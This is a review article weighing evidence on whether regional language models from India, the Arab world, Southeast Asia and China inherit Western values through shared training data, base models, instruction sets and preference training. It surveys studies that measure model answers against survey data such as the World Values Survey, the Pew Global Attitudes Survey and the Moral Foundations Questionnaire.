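# The argument that regional language models converge on Western values through shared data and methods

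## The claim and how a model's values are measured

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to produce text. A regional language model is one that a company, university or government builds or adapts for a particular country, language or region. The Indian company Sarvam AI makes models for Indian languages. Saudi and Chinese institutions built AceGPT for Arabic speakers. AI Singapore, a national programme, makes the SEA-LION family for Southeast Asia. In China, Alibaba makes the Qwen models, the newest of which is Qwen4-Max, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* (2026).

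Sponsors of regional models usually hope for local values as well as local languages. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) describes a "strong assumption" that homegrown models capture the social and cultural nuances of their home state. The opposing argument is that regional models express Western values because they share inputs with Western models, and those inputs carry Western values. On this view, whatever regional developers add is too small, or too closely derived from the same sources, to overwrite those values.

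Shahid (2026) argues in *Computational Orientalism* that a model that draws on Western-dominated text "inherits the frameworks those corpora carry, wherever the model was built". Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, applies the same reasoning to models that developers adapt from someone else's. He argues that further training changes a model's style and format but leaves its cultural defaults unchanged. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, which he declares as a conflict of interest. His own measurements concern the cost of processing different languages, and he relies on earlier papers for the claim about culture.

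Some figures make the argument plausible. English made up roughly 92–95% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, according to *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. One version of SEA-LION started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text were added afterwards, about one for every 360 in the original training. The ratio alone is weak evidence, since text used late in training can affect a model's answers out of proportion to its volume.

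Each step of the chain predicts something that researchers can check.

| Step in the argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regional models share inputs with Western ones | Their text, starting models, example answers or training methods trace back to the same sources | Regional models with separate sources at every stage |
| The shared inputs carry Western values | Models answer like Western respondents before anyone adapts them, and more so the more shared material they contain | No consistent lean, or a lean that comes and goes with the questionnaire |
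| Local additions are too weak | An adapted model answers much as its starting model does | A modest local dataset that reliably moves answers towards the local population |
| Regional models express Western values | Their answers lie closer to those of Western respondents than to those of their own public | Answers closer to the local public |

Regional models could give Western answers for reasons other than shared data and methods. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) found that Indian models answer more like Americans than like Indians, but this could be because developers everywhere train for tolerance and caution, or because the questionnaires push every model the same way. Shahid's own experiment shows how hard it is to separate the convergence from its proposed cause. She had the model Claude score 280 conversations from 0 to 3 for habits of description that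 the critic Edward Said called Orientalist. Falcon3-7B-Instruct, built in Abu Dhabi, averaged 2.18 and GPT-4 averaged 1.73. The regional model did worse, but the two also differ in size, and no independent human coders checked the scores.

### Where a regional developer enters

Training usually has three stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus and picks up most of its knowledge and associations. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on example requests and answers. People write some of these examples, and another model, usually a stronger one, generates others, which researchers call distilled data. In preference training, the last stage, people or models judge which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. In the best-known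 form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements and supplies the reward. Values can enter through the corpus, the example answers or the judges' preferences.

A regional developer can train a model from scratch or further train a base model (an existing model such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen). Sarvam AI built its earlier Sarvam M on Mistral Small, a French model, but trained its two 2026 models from scratch (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* adds that the company curated its own datasets for all three stages of training. Training from scratch avoids a borrowed base model, but the data can still overlap with that of other models, because a company can curate text that others wrote.

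Developers who start from a base model differ in how much of the training they redo. For the third version of SEA-LION, *SEA-LION* describes continued pretraining of two American models, Llama and Gemma, on Southeast Asian languages, followed by instruction tuning, preference training and the merging of several trained versions. For the more recent model described in *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore took Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and did only post-training, the work that follows pretraining, partly by training the new model to imitate another model's word probabilities. If the argument is right, models built this way should inherit their base model's values most strongly.

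Singapore has switched from building on Meta's models to building on Alibaba's Qwen, so its base model is now Chinese. The argument that regional models inherit Western values still holds if Qwen itself leans Western, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that U.S. values persist in Chinese models. If Qwen did not lean Western, a Southeast Asian model built on it could inherit foreign values that are not Western.

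### What counts as Western

Most of this research takes its definition of values from surveys of people. The usual source is the World Values Survey, which covers about 120 countries, and the usual summary of its results is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map is based on ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, national pride, the most important aims for the country, and qualities children should learn at home.

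A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combinations of answers that best capture how respondents differ. The top two become the map's axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The other runs from traditional values to secular values, which put less weight on religion, traditional family values and authority. Western Europe and North America lie towards the self-expression and secular ends. Together the axes account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map omits most of it.

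The meaning of "Western" depends on the instrument used. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede described national cultures on six dimensions, including power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, and uncertainty avoidance. On these dimensions, a Western lean mostly means individualism. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight people give to concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* treats low purity ratings as part of the Western skew in language models.

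For a more concrete comparison, Agarwal and colleagues use questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans disagree. For example, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians said military rule would be a "very bad" way to govern their country. For each question, the researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers with the shares of Indians and of Americans who chose each one. They calculate similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. By this measure, a model is Western if its answers are distributed more like the American ones than the Indian ones, regardless of its position on any cultural map.

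Some researchers reject the whole approach. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing models with survey statistics, including Hofstede's, "goes astray" as a test of cultural alignment, regardless of the scores. The objection has some force, since a model's answer, unlike a person's experience-based answer, may reflect little more than the wording of the question.

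### The result that set the pattern

In the best-known application of the cultural map, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put the ten questions in English to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" or gave it a similar instruction, and for all but GPT-3 they averaged the results over ten such wordings. They converted the answers into map coordinates with the weights and rescaling used for human respondents (x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38; y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01) and measured each model's straight-line distance from each of 107 countries and territories.

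By default, all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, with an average distance of 2.42 across countries. The models agreed closely on self-expression but much less on the traditional–secular axis. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in Jordan reduced its distance from Jordan to 0.36, but the same instruction for Finland raised its distance from Finland to 2.43.

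Tao and colleagues suggested that the lean could come from a skewed training corpus, the English prompts, or the values of a development team based in the United States, but they tested none of these explanations. Later papers often cite their work for the claim that training data causes the lean. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five newer models with downloadable weights and found the same cluster on the self-expression side. All five models come from American companies, so these results cannot separate the explanations either.

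### How steady is the yardstick?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked whether these coordinates mean anything for a single model. They gave the ten questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Each model met every question in 30 wordings, ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The researchers also repeated one fixed wording ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that govern chance in a model's choice of words. For each model and question they then computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

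ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) ÷ spread between models

The ratio divides the sum of a model's two kinds of noise by the differences between models, with each quantity measured as a standard deviation. Above 1, the model's own variation exceeds the differences that a researcher wants to interpret. That happened in 49 (42%) of the 117 cases with enough answers to calculate the ratio. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six questions out of ten, and the small Qwen2.5-3B on none. Adding the two kinds of noise is a strict choice, and the usual formula for independent errors would give fewer ratios above 1. However, the commercial models allowed little or no control over the seed, so their figures understate the noise.

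Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, about the average distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and a country. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Two models from the same family, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, were about 4.8 units apart, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan.

The general lean holds despite these problems. The ratio compares a model with other models, not with countries, so twelve models that all answered like Swedes would score badly because they barely differed from one another. A high ratio is a reason not to rank Qwen against GPT-4o on that question, but it doesn't show where the models lie as a group. All ten models that the researchers could place fell in the self-expression half of the map under neutral wording, and on average the friendly and combative tones pushed them further into it. The noise was large enough to move a model from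 one country's neighbourhood to another's, but it did not move the group across the middle. Half a map is still a coarse location, and this half also includes Uruguay.

AceGPT was one of two models that could not be placed on the map, which requires usable answers to all ten questions. It gave no usable answer about national pride in any of the 30 wordings. The other model, Meta's Llama3.1-8B, lacked usable answers about homosexuality and abortion. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the missing answers to safety training, which teaches models to avoid sensitive subjects. That explanation fits Llama better than AceGPT, which also failed to give a usable answer about its happiness in 24 of 30 wordings. For AceGPT, trouble with an English questionnaire seems at least as likely. For illustration only, the researchers used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, which placed AceGPT nearest to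 countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country close by.

Because of this and the Qwen models' position in the self-expression half, Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains the lean. They reason that if it did, training aimed at Arabic or Chinese speakers should have moved the models towards those populations. They suspect the test, which asks ten questions in English and reduces the answers to two axes. Their suspicion is fair, but AceGPT is weak support for it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) lists AceGPT's second version among the models that developers adapted from a global base model, and the convergence argument predicts that such a base will outweigh the Arabic additions. Qwen is better evidence because Alibaba pretrained it with a lot of Chinese text, but English-only questions cannot show how it answers its main audience.

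Comparing models with countries also has a weakness on the human side, because a country's average hides the disagreement within it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with some 50,000 individual respondents to the European Social Survey. The models' answers agreed more with those of richer, better educated and less religious people. On the full set of questions, country explained at least as much of the variation in agreement as fifteen social characteristics combined, but on a narrower set about personal values it explained much less for most models. The data cover only Europe and Israel, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a model that seems Swedish when compared with the Indian average may still answer much like a secular graduate in Mumbai.

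## What regional models take over: text, base models, instructions and preferences

### Pretraining text

Cultures that appear more often in the pretraining corpus have more influence on what a model writes. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced what the model OLMo-7B wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures back to its training text. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in that text, and none for some rare ones. It also named extremely common items whichever culture it was writing about.

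Even mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, has 3.1 billion lines of English and only 0.96 billion of Arabic. In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024), Naous, Ryan and colleagues gave models Arabic sentences with a gap that only an Arab name, dish or place could sensibly fill. The models often rated Western options as more likely. Models trained only on Arabic text did this too, so English text in the corpus cannot be the whole explanation.

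Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, looked for the cause of models' bias toward Western entities by giving them the same sentences in Arabic and English. They counted how often a model gave a Western entity a higher probability than an Arab one in a sentence that suited only the Arab one. Models made fewer of these errors in English in nearly all cases, although they had trouble with food and drink in both languages. If the bias simply came from English text, they should have made more errors in English. The pattern was similar when models had to pick out a name from a passage. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones, while in English it found about 99% of Arab names and nearly 100% of Western ones.

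Much of the difference came from the Arabic language itself. Many Arab places have names that are also ordinary words (one also means "proposed"), while a Western name spelled in Arabic letters seldom means anything else. The largest models found barely 70% of the ambiguous Arab place names and nearly 90% of the others. Some names also match common words in Farsi or Urdu, which use the same script. The way models split text into tokens adds to the confusion, because a frequent word becomes a single token whether or not it is a name. This problem was most visible in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic with a very large Arabic vocabulary. Models also did badly on names that appeared fewer than ten times in the corpus, so scarcity mattered too, but adding Arabic text would not fix the errors that come from ambiguity.

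None of this measures values, since a model can misread a place name without favouring any position on divorce or democracy. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova came closer in *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024). They continued the pretraining of Google's small multilingual mT5 models on as few as 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia, news articles, the Bible or the Quran, mostly in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They then tested the models on 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences based on World Values Survey questions, in 13 languages that included Farsi and Korean but not Hindi or Russian. Between 7% and 43% of the answers changed, depending on the text and the language of the question. On average, only 14% of the changes were particular to one training language. A little extra text can therefore change a model's answers, but not necessarily towards the views of the people who wrote it. The models were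 tiny by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's regional models.

### Base models

A developer who starts from a base model takes over all of its pretraining. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much difference local training then makes. They compared six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones, including the models that several of the Indian ones were built on.

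For opinions they used 94 Pew questions. A model's similarity to India minus its similarity to the United States shows which way it leans, but the possible lean is smaller on questions where the two publics are closer together. The researchers therefore divided by the distance between the publics to get a normalised cultural alignment differential:

nCAD = (Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)) ÷ (1 − Sim(India, US))

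The score is +1 when a model's answers match the Indian distribution exactly, −1 when they match the American one, and 0 when they are equally close to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's similarity is 0.50 to India and 0.62 to the United States, and that the two publics' similarity to each other is 0.40. The score is (0.50 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = −0.20, a lean of 20% towards the United States. If the publics' similarity to each other were 0.60, the same model would score −0.30.

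No model leaned significantly towards India when the researchers asked the questions in English without further instructions. Sarvam-M leaned 22% towards the United States, more than its base model, Mistral 3.1, did. On the question about military rule, Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", the answer most Americans gave. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned towards the United States, while the other three were close to neutral.

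The comparison with base models is less discouraging than the overall result. The table gives the similarity to India minus the similarity to the United States, before normalisation, and the scores on two tests of Indian customs.

| Base model → Indian model | India minus US similarity | Indian cultural facts | Indian etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | −0.10 → −0.11 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |
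| Gemma → Aryabhatta | −0.11 → +0.02 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | −0.04 → −0.01 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | −0.04 → 0.00 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |

Three of the four Indian models leaned less towards the United States than their bases did. The fourth, Sarvam-M, leaned more, but by only 0.01 before normalisation. This may not mean that the three had learned Indian views. Aryabhatta's similarity to India rose from 0.23 to 0.59, but its similarity to the United States rose too, from 0.34 to 0.57. A model that spreads its probability over all the answers will match any divided public more closely than one that puts 99% on a single answer, so weaker or less certain models can look more neutral.

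The pairs also don't isolate the effect of Indian training. Indian developers often start from a global company's model without instruction tuning, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with the instruction-tuned versions, because their tests require a model that follows instructions. An Indian model could lean less towards the United States because it never went through the global company's later training.

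Sarvam-M's biggest loss was in etiquette. The test describes a scene in India and asks whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, with yes, no and neither as the options. Sarvam-M scored 35%, down from Mistral's 61% and close to the 33% expected from guessing. In one scene, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Sarvam-M accepted this, while Mistral correctly rejected it. There were only 29 Indian scenes, so the drop amounts to seven or eight scenes. Part of it also looks like a general loss of skill, because even when the question stated the relevant rule, Sarvam-M scored 14 points below Mistral on Indian scenes and 11 points below it on American ones.

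On the cultural map, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models under the default instructions. Some other prompts brought Sarvam-M closer to India, but Mistral was closer still. Telling models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only 6%. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but also moved them towards the United States. On the Pew questions, no way of prompting raised the Indian models' average nCAD by more than 0.06.

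The researchers also asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unaided ones than texts written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559). For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian; they included pizza and Oprah Winfrey. It usually proposed Diwali as a festival, where GPT-4o proposed Christmas, but it suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions became Indian, but it still described them in stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The study shows that the Western lean reaches users, but it can't show that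 Mistral was the source, because no one wrote with Mistral's suggestions.

Krutrim-2 is the most important case for judging whether a model needs a borrowed base to lean towards the United States. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as apparently pretrained from scratch by an Indian company, yet its similarity to American opinion exceeded its similarity to Indian opinion by 0.11, as much as Sarvam-M's. If that description is right, a borrowed base isn't necessary. The developer, Krutrim, says it built the model on the "Mistral-NeMo architecture" and describes its own pretraining on English, Indian-language and synthetic text. A company can copy an architecture, which is a model's design, without copying the numbers that another company's model learned. Krutrim doesn't say whether it reused those numbers too.

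A shared base doesn't determine every answer either. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two chat models descended from Llama 2 in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, one tuned for English and the other for Chinese. They asked each to answer as an American, a Chinese person and someone from an Arab country. When asked about pride in its nationality, the Chinese-tuned model answered "very proud" in all three roles. The English-tuned one answered "not very proud" as an American and gave no answer in the other two roles. Later training clearly changed some answers, but not always believably. The Chinese-tuned model also described Chinese people and Arabs as "never" happy. On many other questions, both models gave much the same answer. Neither this comparison nor the Indian one covers the recent versions of SEA-LION, which start from Alibaba's Qwen, so they can't show what a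 Southeast Asian model inherits from a Chinese base.

### Instructions and distilled data

Much of the instruction data for Indian models began in English. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction sets and added only a little original Hindi text, such as 6,000 how-to articles. Translation changes the language of an example but keeps its subject and its assumptions about what makes a good answer. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this small amount of translated text can't offset Western-dominated pretraining. They didn't test the idea by training a model on different data, and their results fit it only loosely. Two of the models trained on translated instructions, Airavata and Gajendra, were among the most neutral on the Pew questions.

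Text written by other models can also enter training data without anyone choosing it. Krutrim's first model sometimes claimed that another AI laboratory had built it, which the company blames partly on the amount of synthetic text on the web. The mistake is good evidence that the model had absorbed text by or about other companies' models, but it doesn't establish whether the model also absorbed those models' values.

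Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran a controlled experiment on how instruction data affects a model's positions. They tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two popular datasets, either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. At intervals during training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply's stance on the issue was supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

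Instruction tuning changed the models' positions early and by a large amount. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral reply but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. The models learned the balance of positions in their examples: about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

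These results make it plausible that instruction data passes on values, even when its makers only wanted to teach a model to follow requests. They are also evidence against the idea that distilled data pushes every model the same way, since models wrote the answers in both datasets. But Bhatia and colleagues measured the models' positions on issues in English and didn't compare them with public opinion in any country. Support for immigration is not in itself a Western value, and some of Alpaca's effect may be a general tendency to agree. The experiment also leaves out any values the models had already acquired in pretraining.

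### Preferences

Developers aim at values most openly during preference training. *Krutrim LLM* (2025) reports that the developers of India's Krutrim used this stage to make the model adhere closely to "the values and preferences of its intended audience". Their method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

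Bhatia and colleagues trained their instruction-tuned models further on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two standard preference datasets, using DPO and two other methods. Most of the models' positions changed little, though there were exceptions, such as one method that raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same position and differ in length, tone or style.

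To test this, the researchers wrote a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with two opposing answers. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for RLHF, barely changed it, probably because PPO penalises a model for departing from its starting point. Preference training can therefore instil values, but only with suitable data and a method that lets the model change enough.

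Ordinary ratings from local people may not supply that data. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They found that people prefer one response over another partly because they agree with its values and partly because they like its other qualities. They recommend asking people directly which values should take priority in a given situation.

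An earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), seems to contradict the finding that preference training changes little. Ryan, Held and Yang compared models before and after their developers turned them into chat assistants, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before this training, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, but afterwards it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Its lean towards the United States also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan, and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to China. Other models moved in the same direction, but their position relative to Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

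The two studies are compatible because Meta used both instruction tuning and preference training to turn Llama 2 into an assistant. Meta never released the version between the two stages, so Ryan and colleagues could not tell which stage changed the model. If Llama behaves as it did in the later experiment, instruction tuning is the more likely cause.

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train a chat model called Starling. A reward model scores answers during RLHF. They had it score every country as an answer to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched the one Americans gave in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). Yet training Starling with this reward model did not give it the same ranking. Its answers about countries stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral, and the Llama models'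 answers also resembled one another. On subjects that preference training doesn't cover, the base model seems to matter more.

Shared post-training methods don't push every model towards Western individualism either. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested models on conflicts between a local custom and someone's personal preference, such as whether a visitor to Afghanistan should cover her hair. After instruction tuning, Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen favoured the personal preference more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards the custom.

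When training does change a model's opinions in one language, it can also change them in others. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used DPO on English party manifestos to push two multilingual models to the left or right. The models' answers shifted almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. A regional model could therefore pick up political opinions from English preference data even if its users never write in English. However, the experiment covered only Western European languages, and the researchers chose the data for a political contrast that standard preference datasets mostly lack.

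## Whether prompt language or country of origin explains the differences

If shared data and methods push models towards the same values, a Chinese model and an American one should give similar answers to the same question. Some researchers argue that the language of the question matters more than who built the model. If they are right, a regional model might express local values whenever its users write in their own language.

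### The case for language

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, made an early case that prompt language was the most significant factor in the differences. They gave Hofstede's survey to six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Qwen, and the French model Mixtral. Each model answered in English and in Chinese as 54 invented people of different nationalities, ages and genders. The researchers scored each shift in answers against the differences between nations in Hofstede's human data, with a score above 1 meaning a shift larger than those differences. Switching language produced scores from 0.58 to 1.36, depending on the model, while changing the invented person's nationality made little difference.

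The study's own control weakens that conclusion. Shuffling the answer options should not change a model's answers, but it produced scores between 0.23 and 1.03. In Mixtral and one of the Qwen models, it shifted the answers more than changing the language did, although language had the larger effect on average (0.81 against 0.57). The score also doesn't measure the direction of a shift, so it can show that a model answers differently in Chinese, but not that it answers more like Chinese people.

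Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, did predict a direction, based on two contrasts from cultural psychology. People with an interdependent orientation give more weight to social norms and relationships than to personal wishes, and holistic thinkers explain behaviour by circumstances more than by character. Earlier research had found both tendencies stronger among Chinese people than among Americans. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and collected 100 answers per measure in each language, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025).

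GPT, an American model, and a Chinese model both gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, GPT was also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about the customer's family than one about the customer alone. The shift in both models suggests that prompt language affects a model's answers regardless of who developed it.

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) replied that two models and 4 to 12 questions per task were too few. They tested four American and four Chinese models on 30 to 60 new items per task and found almost no overall effect of language or origin. In one task, the models rated how likely a situation, such as a quarrel between two people, was to improve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating differed by 0.005 between the languages, whereas adding a remark that people often change raised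 it by 0.165. In another task, the models rated explanations of people's behaviour on a seven-point scale. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, but GPT's and ERNIE's were about 0.18 points lower.

Sun and Wang could not repeat the original tests exactly, because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. Predicting whether a quarrel will end is also a different task from agreeing with statements about loyalty to a group. The task about explaining behaviour told every model to answer as an "average Chinese person", whatever the language. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the effect that Sun and Wang were looking for. Their results are good evidence that the effect doesn't extend to every task and model, but weaker evidence that the original finding was wrong.

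### Twenty models and two publics

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of a large sample of people, which neither side did. They tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones on the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model answered in English and in Chinese. In each language, the researchers told it that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They repeated every combination 20 times.

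About 500 people per country answered the first questionnaire, and more than 2,300 per country answered the second. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that each person's and each model's average was zero, then calculated the cosine similarity between the ratings, which is 1 when two sets rise and fall together in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The researchers then estimated how much closer a model's answers were to a respondent's when the prompt language, the model's assigned nationality or its country of origin matched the respondent's country.

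| What matched the respondent's country | Added similarity, World Values Survey | Added similarity, Moral Foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Nationality assigned to the model | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Model origin | 0.008 | 0.004 |

These effects look clearer next to the gap they would have to close. On the World Values Survey questions, switching from English to Chinese brings a model about 0.042 closer to Chinese respondents and takes it about 0.042 further from Americans. The same reasoning applies to origin:

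narrowing from language = 2 × 0.042 = 0.084

narrowing from origin = 2 × 0.008 = 0.016

The models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30. By this measure, prompt language had about five times as much effect as country of origin, but neither effect was nearly large enough to close that gap.

The comparison is rough because the 0.30 comes from a separate regression, which left out five models that refused some questions, such as the one on abortion. The regression in the table left out three. The separate regression also compared each public with answers in its own language, so the 0.30 is the gap left after matching the language had narrowed it. In that regression, the gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, so origin looks a little more important but still minor.

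The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, whose developers do their own pretraining, so a model can evidently lean towards American answers without an American base model. Haslett and colleagues speculate that the causes may be English-heavy text, data distilled from American models, and preference training that rewards harmlessness. They varied none of these, so their experiment provides much stronger evidence that Chinese and American models are similar than it does for any explanation of the similarity.

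A few subjects account for much of the gap. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about care, or avoiding harm to others, while Chinese respondents gave these only average ratings. Removing the care statements reduced the gap by about a third. On the World Values Survey, the questions that contributed most were about homosexuality, casual sex, parents beating children and wrongly claiming government benefits. The models and the Americans were more accepting of the first two than the Chinese public, and less accepting of the last two. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

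The Moral Foundations result needs some caution because the questionnaire is poor at telling the Chinese and American publics apart. The Chinese respondents' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. However, the lean toward American answers was much stronger in every model, and the World Values Survey questions didn't have this problem.

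### Different answers and local answers

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, extended the comparison to 11 languages, each paired with one country or region. They put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey to ten models, seven American, two Chinese and one French. First-language speakers corrected the translations. Some prompts asked for the perspective of a human and varied only the language. Others were country prompts, which told the model to answer as a person of a named nationality, either in English or in the country's own language.

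The researchers compared the models' answers with people's in two ways. For each question, they tested whether a model's answers varied between countries as people's answers do. For each country, they tested whether the model's answers to 23 World Values Survey questions followed the same pattern of high and low ratings as the public's. Both measures are correlations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

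| Prompt | Variation between countries, World Values Survey | Variation between countries, Hofstede | Match with the intended country's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Country named, in English | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Country named, in the local language | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Naming the country helped more than using its language, and doing both was no better overall than naming the country in an English prompt. The averages in the last column also make the models look better than they are, because the models' answers match those of some countries well whatever the prompt. When the researchers asked questions in Chinese without naming a country, the answers had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of Chinese respondents, compared with 0.78 for Americans and 0.81 for Germans. Across all prompts, the models' answers were closest to those of people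 in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

"Western" is an imperfect description of the lean because the group includes Japan. Japanese respondents answer these questions much as Germans do, and all four countries are rich and fairly secular. The models also gave answers near the middle of the scale on many subjects and strong answers on only a few. For example, they put the environment ahead of economic growth in 98% of their answers, while the share of people who did so ranged by country from about a third to under three quarters. In the prompts for China, they rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 8.4 out of 10 on average, while Chinese respondents rated it at 2.3.

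The two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen, didn't stand out from the others on any measure. With only two Chinese models, the study could have missed a modest effect of country of origin, but its result agrees with that of Haslett and colleagues. The newest models in either study date from 2025, so neither covers current ones such as Qwen4-Max.

Changing the prompt language affected the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but most of that change had little to do with the views of the people who speak the language. As a group, the models rated religion as far more important in Arabic than in Chinese, which matches the difference between Egyptian and Chinese respondents, but DeepSeek rated it as less important in Arabic than in Chinese. Aksoy (2025), whose work Haslett and colleagues discuss, found that several models rated moral purity higher in English and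 French than in Chinese and Japanese, even though the usual Western lean includes low purity ratings. Prompting in Hindi moved the Indian models towards both India and the United States.

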